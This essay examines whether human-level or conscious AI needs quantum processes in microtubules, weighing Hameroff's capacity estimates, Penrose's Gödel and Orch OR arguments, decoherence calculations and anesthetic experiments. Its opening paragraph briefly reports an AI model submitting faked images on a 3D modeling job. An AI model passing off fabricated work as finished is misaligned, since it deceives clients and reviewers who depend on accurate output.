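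Even the best of these models therefore still fails more than half the projects. Some of the failures are surprising for a system that can do days of programming. On a 3D modeling job, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Results at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, are similar. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own jobs, and the leading models averaged 65 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

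Human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, does not exist yet. But if a machine needed a billion times more computing to match the brain, we would hardly expect it to complete two-fifths of a varied set of professional projects. More operations also explain only part of the recent progress. Part of the rise on the Remote Labor Index by July came from larger budgets, and part came from adding a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

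Kaplan argues that better algorithms have improved AI capabilities more than computing power has in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data. A shortage could therefore slow AI down, but that does not support a target of 10^25 operations per second.

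Hameroff could still argue that the abilities AI lacks, such as good judgment, are the ones that depend on microtubules. No measurement so far rules this out. But his estimate of the brain's capacity gives no reason to think that these abilities depend on microtubules more than others do, and models' judgment has been improving on computers that are far too slow by his standard.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

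Penrose has a different argument against human-level AI, and if it is sound, no increase in computing speed will make such AI possible. It rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that if such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, it cannot prove some true statements about whole numbers. One of these statements expresses the system's own consistency.

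In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose applied this to mathematicians. Suppose a mathematician recognizes truths by following an algorithm. The algorithm corresponds to some formal system, F, which cannot prove its own consistency. The mathematician, looking at F from outside, can see that F is consistent, and so knows something F cannot prove. The mathematician is therefore not following that algorithm. Since the same argument applies to any algorithm, Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not computable.

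The argument would also count against Hameroff's microtubule automaton. The automaton follows fixed rules, so an ordinary computer could simulate it, however slowly. Running at 10^27 operations per second would not let it do anything uncomputable.

The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that F is consistent. Aaronson is very confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, thinks the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent too, and says he doesn't know about one stronger system. People judge consistency by trial and error, and a computer program could use the same fallible process. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, and nobody has shown that human mathematicians meet that condition. Alan Turing gave essentially this answer in 1950, in the paper that proposed the Turing test, and most of Penrose's critics gave it again in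 the 1990s.

When Penrose met Aaronson in 2016, he surprised him by offering to drop his argument from Gödel's theorem and argue from evolution instead. Penrose reasoned that natural selection could not have produced an algorithm for finding mathematical truths, because it would not have helped our ancestors escape predators. Selection must have given us a general capacity to understand, which we now apply to mathematics, and he holds that understanding is not algorithmic. The evolutionary part of the argument is plausible, but the last step assumes what Penrose set out to prove, because a general capacity could also be an algorithm.

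AI now does mathematics at the highest level. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that generations of mathematicians had failed to settle. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. These results contradict the view that Penrose showed computers could not contribute to deep mathematics.

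These proofs do not refute the argument. A proof is a finite chain of steps from accepted axioms, so a program that listed every possible chain would eventually reach any given proof, though it might take longer than the age of the universe. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns statements that a given set of axioms can neither prove nor disprove. To settle those statements, someone has to decide which new axioms to trust, and finding a proof from the old axioms doesn't test that ability.

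The proofs leave Penrose with fewer differences to cite between mathematicians and machines. If a machine can find the proof, explain it and make sensible guesses about which axioms are safe, the remaining difference is that the mathematician, unlike the machine, "really" sees the truth. Aaronson replies that the argument then no longer needs axioms and might as well be about the taste of a strawberry.

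## Does consciousness need quantum processes that computers lack?

Under Hameroff's capacity figure, the brain was still a computer, though a much bigger one. In his memoir, Hameroff recalls someone asking him how computation in microtubules, even if it was real, would explain feelings such as love or pain. He didn't know, and the question left him "slightly shaken". The same person told him to read *The Emperor's New Mind*, in which Penrose proposed a physical mechanism for consciousness but had no biological structure to house it. Hameroff, who had a structure but no mechanism, wrote to Penrose, and they met in Oxford in the autumn of 1992.

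If the theory they built, Orch OR, is right, no number of operations will make a digital computer conscious. This is different from the objection that computers perform too few operations, which engineers can overcome with faster chips.

### How Orch OR works

Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of two states, such as two positions. Nobody sees a table in two places, and physicists disagree about why. Part of the answer is decoherence. Air molecules, ions and light bounce off an object and carry away information about where it is, and the superposition then no longer has any detectable effect.

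Penrose thinks that superpositions also collapse without outside help. In general relativity, mass curves space-time, so an object in two positions would curve it in two ways at once. He holds that this is unstable and lasts only for a time

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the superposition, roughly the energy needed to pull its two copies apart against their own gravity. A heavy object collapses almost at once, while a single electron could stay superposed for ages. Penrose adds that each collapse is a moment of experience, and that its outcome is not random but depends on something noncomputable in the structure of space-time. The noncomputable part connects the theory to his argument from Gödel's theorem.

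In Hameroff and Penrose's account, the process begins when tubulins in a neuron's dendrites and cell body enter superpositions of their two dipole states. The superposed tubulins influence one another and so perform a quantum computation. Signals from synapses tune, or "orchestrate", this computation through proteins attached to the microtubules. As more tubulins join, E_G grows until the whole superposition collapses. Each tubulin is then in one definite state, the person has a moment of experience, and the resulting pattern helps determine whether the neuron fires. Collapses also happen outside brains, including in laptops, but they lack this orchestration and are only "proto-conscious".

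On a trip to the Grand Canyon in 1994, Hameroff and Roger Penrose calculated how many tubulins a conscious event would need. They set τ, the time until collapse, at 25 milliseconds, which is one cycle of gamma synchrony at 40 hertz. They considered three ways a tubulin could separate from itself. The whole protein could shift, each of its atomic nuclei could shift by about its own width, or each proton and neutron could. The nuclei gave the largest gravitational self-energy, E_G, so they used that case and got 2 × 10^10 tubulins. If each neuron has 10^9 tubulins and 0.1 percent of them take part, the event involves about 20,000 neurons.

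Hameroff was delighted, because Francis Crick, Christof Koch and others had estimated that consciousness requires groups of tens to hundreds of thousands of neurons. But nobody had measured the 0.1 percent, which he borrowed from superconductors. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński later used 10 percent in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, and their totals imply only 10^7 tubulins per neuron, a hundredth of the count behind Hameroff's figure of 10^27 operations per second. At 10 megahertz, the lower count gives 10^25 operations per second, the number he presented at the Summit.

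### Can a superposition last long enough in the brain?

An E_G that produces collapse in 25 milliseconds is about 4 × 10^-33 joules, a trillionth of the thermal energy of one molecule at body temperature. Gravity can end the superposition only if nothing else in the cell disrupts it first.

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a quantum superposition in a microtubule would last. He modeled the quantum state as a kink, a moving boundary between tubulins whose dipoles point in opposite directions, with a charge of about 1,000 electrons. He placed the kink in a superposition of two positions at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. The electric force from the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid would destroy the superposition in about 10^-13 seconds, whereas speech and thought take a hundredth of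 a second or more.

Hagan and colleagues replied that no one had proposed a superposed kink. In Orch OR, the two superposed positions of each nucleus in a tubulin are only femtometres (millionths of a nanometre) apart. The predicted time is inversely proportional to the separation, so using this smaller separation alone lengthens the time about ten million times. They also treated tubulin as a dipole instead of a net charge, and accounted for how water weakens electric forces. Their result was 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, still at least 250 times too short. To reach 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds, they supposed that a gel of actin, another protein in the cell's skeleton, surrounds the microtubules and orders the water near them.

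A separation of femtometres is hard to defend. Hameroff says that a tubulin's nuclei move by femtometres when its dipole switches, but nearby ions respond to electric charge, and an electric dipole in superposition has its charge in two places. When the Tsukuba group switched tubulins under a microscope, the center of charge moved by 0.3 nanometres, about 60,000 times the width of a carbon nucleus. With that separation, the formula that Hagan and colleagues used gives a decoherence time of 10^-10 to 10^-9 seconds. A superposition of magnetic orientations, which Hameroff also allows, would be less affected by nearby charges, but nobody has demonstrated one in a microtubule.

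Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, criticized both sides. Hagan and colleagues had noticed that under Tegmark's formula, superpositions last longer as temperature rises, the opposite of what experiments find. Rosa and Faber traced this to an approximation that fails near absolute zero but works at body temperature. When they put Tegmark's distances into the formula for dipoles, they got about 10^-10 seconds. Their summary table gives 10^-16 for dipoles, so the exact number is unreliable, but the calculation confirms that the longer estimate depends heavily on using femtometre distances. They concluded that decoherence rules out Orch OR, though they would keep a theory in which decoherence itself produces consciousness.

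Tegmark also argued, without relying on kinks, that if different firing patterns correspond to different experiences, any quantum process involved in experience must communicate with neurons, which decohere in about 10^-20 seconds. Hagan and colleagues answered that the gel isolates the microtubules while they compute, then dissolves so that they can communicate. This answer is consistent, since Orch OR needs the result to affect the neuron only after the collapse, but it requires the gel to form and dissolve in sync with conscious moments.

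By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had proposed much shorter moments. They suggested that collapses might occur ten million times a second, in step with the resonances reported from Tsukuba, so a superposition would have to survive for only 10^-7 seconds. No gel could cycle that fast, but none would be needed if Hagan and colleagues' estimate was right. On this account, gamma synchrony would be a beat, the slow rise and fall produced when two fast vibrations differ slightly in frequency.

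By Penrose's formula, collapsing 250,000 times sooner requires 250,000 times as much E_G, or about 5 × 10^15 tubulins. If 0.1 percent of each neuron's tubulins took part, a single event would have to span five billion neurons, and even if all of them took part, it would have to span five million. The beats also still require the vibrations to stay regular for a long time. Two vibrations near 10 megahertz produce a steady 40-hertz beat only if each stays regular for about 250,000 cycles, or 25 milliseconds.

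Hameroff writes that experiments have demonstrated coherence lasting 10^-4 seconds in microtubules, but he is relying on the group's measurements of electrical conduction. Aaronson recalls Penrose saying, in a discussion with him in 2016, that such experiments showed striking conductivity but not yet quantum coherence.

Hameroff also cites quantum behavior in photosynthesis, and the memoir asks why our brains couldn't do what a tomato or a rutabaga can. This is a fair answer to anyone who says warm, wet tissue rules out quantum effects altogether. But the coherence reported in photosynthesis lasts less than a trillionth of a second, at least 100,000 times too short for even the revised theory.

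### Anesthetics and microtubules

Hameroff expects anesthetics to act where consciousness originates, so he has always wanted to know whether they act on microtubules. In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland objected that colchicine, a drug for gout, breaks microtubules down, yet patients who take it stay conscious. Hameroff answered that colchicine doesn't get from the blood into the brain, and that it profoundly impaired mice when researchers injected it there. His answer explains why the gout patients stay conscious, but the mouse result shows only that brains need microtubules, which would be true even if microtubules did nothing except carry supplies.

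Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tried the opposite approach. They injected male rats with epothilone B, which enters the brain and makes microtubules more stable, and exposed them to 4 percent isoflurane, an anesthetic gas. They timed how long each rat took to stop righting itself when placed on its back. According to *Conscious active inference II*, which comes from the same laboratory and argues for Orch OR, the rats took 69 seconds longer to stop, on average, after the drug than before it, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations.

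That is a large effect, and *Quantum theories of consciousness*, a critical review, reports that later work broadly replicated it with other drugs that act on microtubules. This is good evidence that microtubules play some part in how isoflurane works. But the microtubule-stabilizing drug only delayed the loss of the reflex, and Khan and colleagues list ion channels, receptors, mitochondria and synaptic proteins among isoflurane's other possible targets. Stabilizing microtubules could also alter the transport of receptors to synapses, which would change a rat's response to anesthesia without any quantum effect.

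*Conscious active inference II* adds a study in which surgical patients who had received microtubule-stabilizing chemotherapy were slightly resistant to anesthetics. This is odd support for the theory, because the paper also notes that such chemotherapy generally penetrates the brain poorly.

### Light, anesthetics and quantum effects

Other experiments look for quantum effects directly, using the tryptophan in tubulin, which absorbs ultraviolet light. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* describes one that measured how far the absorbed energy travels through a microtubule, passing from one tryptophan to the next. The distance fell from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 with the anesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with isoflurane. Anesthetics therefore weaken a process in microtubules that depends on quantum physics. But a tubulin is about 8 nanometres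 long, so the energy typically travels less than the length of one, while Orch OR needs billions of tubulins to share a single state.

Superradiance involves more of the structure. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules re-emit a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorb than separate tubulins do, which they attributed to many tryptophans emitting together. The effect occurs in water at room temperature, which counts against the claim that no cooperative quantum effect could survive those conditions. But it ends within nanoseconds, and the researchers used an ultraviolet lamp to produce it, while in the brain the cell's own chemistry would have to supply the light.

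Hameroff's supporters also rely on the Meyer-Overton correlation, the old finding that anesthetics that dissolve better in oil are more potent. Computer models of anesthetics binding to tubulin reproduce this correlation, and *Self-referential processing* treats that as a sign that microtubules are the main target of anesthetics. *Quantum theories of consciousness* notes that only computer modeling has so far shown the correlation for quantum effects in microtubules. It suggests measuring energy transfer in real microtubules with several anesthetics at several doses, and registering the prediction in advance.

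Even a perfect correlation between anesthetics' potency and their effect on a physical process would not show that the process is involved in consciousness. In 1983, Hameroff and Watt tested anesthetics in a corona chamber, where a high voltage drives an electric discharge through gas. More potent anesthetics suppressed the discharge more, though no one thinks the discharge was conscious. According to the notes for an episode of the podcast Diamond Mind, Hameroff is now looking for quantum oscillations that anesthetics affect in samples from the asteroid Bennu, to test whether primitive feelings came before life. Even if he finds them, the corona chamber results suggest that anesthetics could affect such oscillations without any feeling being involved.

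### Testing the collapse

Penrose proposed that collapse happens in all matter, so physicists can test the idea without studying brains. In physicist Lajos Diósi's version, collapse jolts charged particles, so ordinary matter should constantly give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi, Diósi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In 2021 they reported too little of it for the simplest form of Diósi's version to be true. Diósi and several of the same physicists then applied the result to Orch OR and found the theory highly implausible if it depends on that form of collapse.

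Penrose's own proposal doesn't predict the radiation, so it hasn't been ruled out. That is partly because it specifies when a superposition should collapse but gives no equations for how. Aaronson would bet that standard quantum mechanics will keep passing its tests, as it had for 90 years when he spoke, but he welcomes the experiments, including those of physicist Dirk Bouwmeester.

Some former opponents have become interested in testing quantum theories of consciousness. Koch dismissed Orch OR in a footnote in his 2004 book, but he and Bouwmeester later co-wrote *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author works at Google Quantum AI. None of the experiments so far, on rats, light or germanium, has tested whether a collapse is an experience. Penrose and Hameroff postulate that it is, and the formula for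 τ would be the same without that postulate.

### Is neural computation enough?

In *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?* (2006), Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues compare looking for thought in quantum physics to explaining how birds fly by the way atoms bond in feathers. Feathers would fall apart without those bonds, but their shape, stiffness and strength explain flight. Litt and colleagues argue that the firing of neurons likewise explains perception, memory and reasoning. Timing a neuron's firing to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in its signals, so quantum events that last 10^-13 seconds average out as noise.

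The argument from timing is weaker than the analogy, because fast steps can add up to a slow result, as they do in any computer. Litt and colleagues are more persuasive when they ask what is special about the brain's microtubules, since plants and animals have microtubules throughout their bodies. They ask whether carrots and rutabagas are conscious too. Hameroff and Penrose reply that microtubules in dendrites are more stable than those in dividing cells and form networks of mixed orientation. These differences are real, but nobody has connected them to quantum states.

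Litt and colleagues also note that every general anesthetic then in use acted on at least one type of ion channel that opens in response to a chemical signal. They saw no need for a quantum account of anesthesia. The later rat experiments suggest that anesthetics may not work through these channels alone, but they do not refute the ion-channel explanation.

It is less clear, however, that experience is something a brain does in the way that flight is something a wing does. Hagan and colleagues support this doubt with the binding problem: the brain handles color, shape and sound in different places, yet a person has one experience of them all. They argue that a classical brain is only a collection of local events that we choose to describe as one thing, whereas a quantum state shared by many particles is a whole in its own right. Tegmark had pointed out that classical objects can also have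 collective patterns, such as the vibration of a guitar string. Hagan and colleagues answer that the vibration is just our shorthand for what the parts of the string are doing.

This is the most interesting reason to look to quantum physics, but it proves too little. A superconductor also contains a quantum state that many electrons share, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Chalmers has long objected that quantum processes don't solve the hard problem, because we can still ask why they should come with experience. Hameroff and Penrose can reply that experience is a basic feature of the universe, present in every collapse, but a computationalist could just as well say that it is a basic feature of certain computations.

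Aaronson makes a similar complaint about uncomputable physics. Even if the brain could solve problems no ordinary computer can, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop, a device with that power seems to him just as robotic as a laptop. He asks whether a "big hardware upgrade" makes consciousness any less mysterious. Yet he credits Penrose with naming a physical property that brains have and computers lack, which most skeptics about machine consciousness avoid doing. Penrose sees that the property has to come from new physics, because a digital computer could simulate an ordinary quantum computer, given enough time.

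### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

In the 1990s, Chalmers developed the idea of gradually replacing neurons with chips into a detailed argument about experience. If the chips respond exactly as the old neurons did, the person behaves normally throughout. If the resulting silicon brain has no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement.

Consciousness might vanish all at once, but then a single neuron would make the difference between a full inner life and none. Or it might fade, so that halfway through the replacement the person would feel only faint pain while sincerely reporting agony. They would be badly wrong about their own experience even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that consciousness depends on the brain's organization, not its material. He doesn't claim to have proved this,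 since a being could conceivably be that wrong about itself.

If Orch OR is right, the argument fails at its first step, because noncomputable collapses help to decide when a neuron fires and no digital chip can respond exactly as the neuron would. This objection depends entirely on Penrose's new physics. Mitchell Porter, who once worked for Hameroff and still finds the evidence for quantum biology in thought lacking, points out that hidden processes inside neurons may only mean that the simulation needs finer detail. In an interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, Aaronson says the question is whether the brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer" of things like neurons and synapse strengths, with the molecules underneath adding only noise.

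### Could engineers build the quantum part?

Chalmers's argument would also work with chips that contained whatever produces the collapses, and Kurzweil said in 2005 that engineers could copy such a mechanism if the brain used one. Existing quantum computers would probably not meet the theory's requirements for consciousness. They typically store information in electrons, light or a few atoms, which have so little mass that, by Penrose's formula, they would take far longer to collapse than any calculation lasts. A conscious machine would need to move enough mass, keep it isolated for long enough, and orchestrate the result.

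Hameroff can hardly object in principle to minds existing outside the brain, since he ended his 1987 book with human minds living in large arrays of microtubules and in 2013 proposed teleporting a mind's quantum states into another material. The Diamond Mind notes describe him as convinced that silicon computers cannot be conscious because they lack quantum properties unique to carbon-based structures, but open to quantum computers made of organic molecules. Ruling out silicon is harder to justify than ruling out digital computing, because Penrose's formula contains mass and distance but no term for carbon.

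Aaronson suggests testing such views by asking whether a believer would act on them. If a humanoid robot pleaded for its life, would a believer in Orch OR tell it that it had no microtubules, and then shoot it? The robot's intelligence could not prove to Hameroff that it was conscious, since he accepted in 2009 that a computer could be very intelligent and feel nothing.
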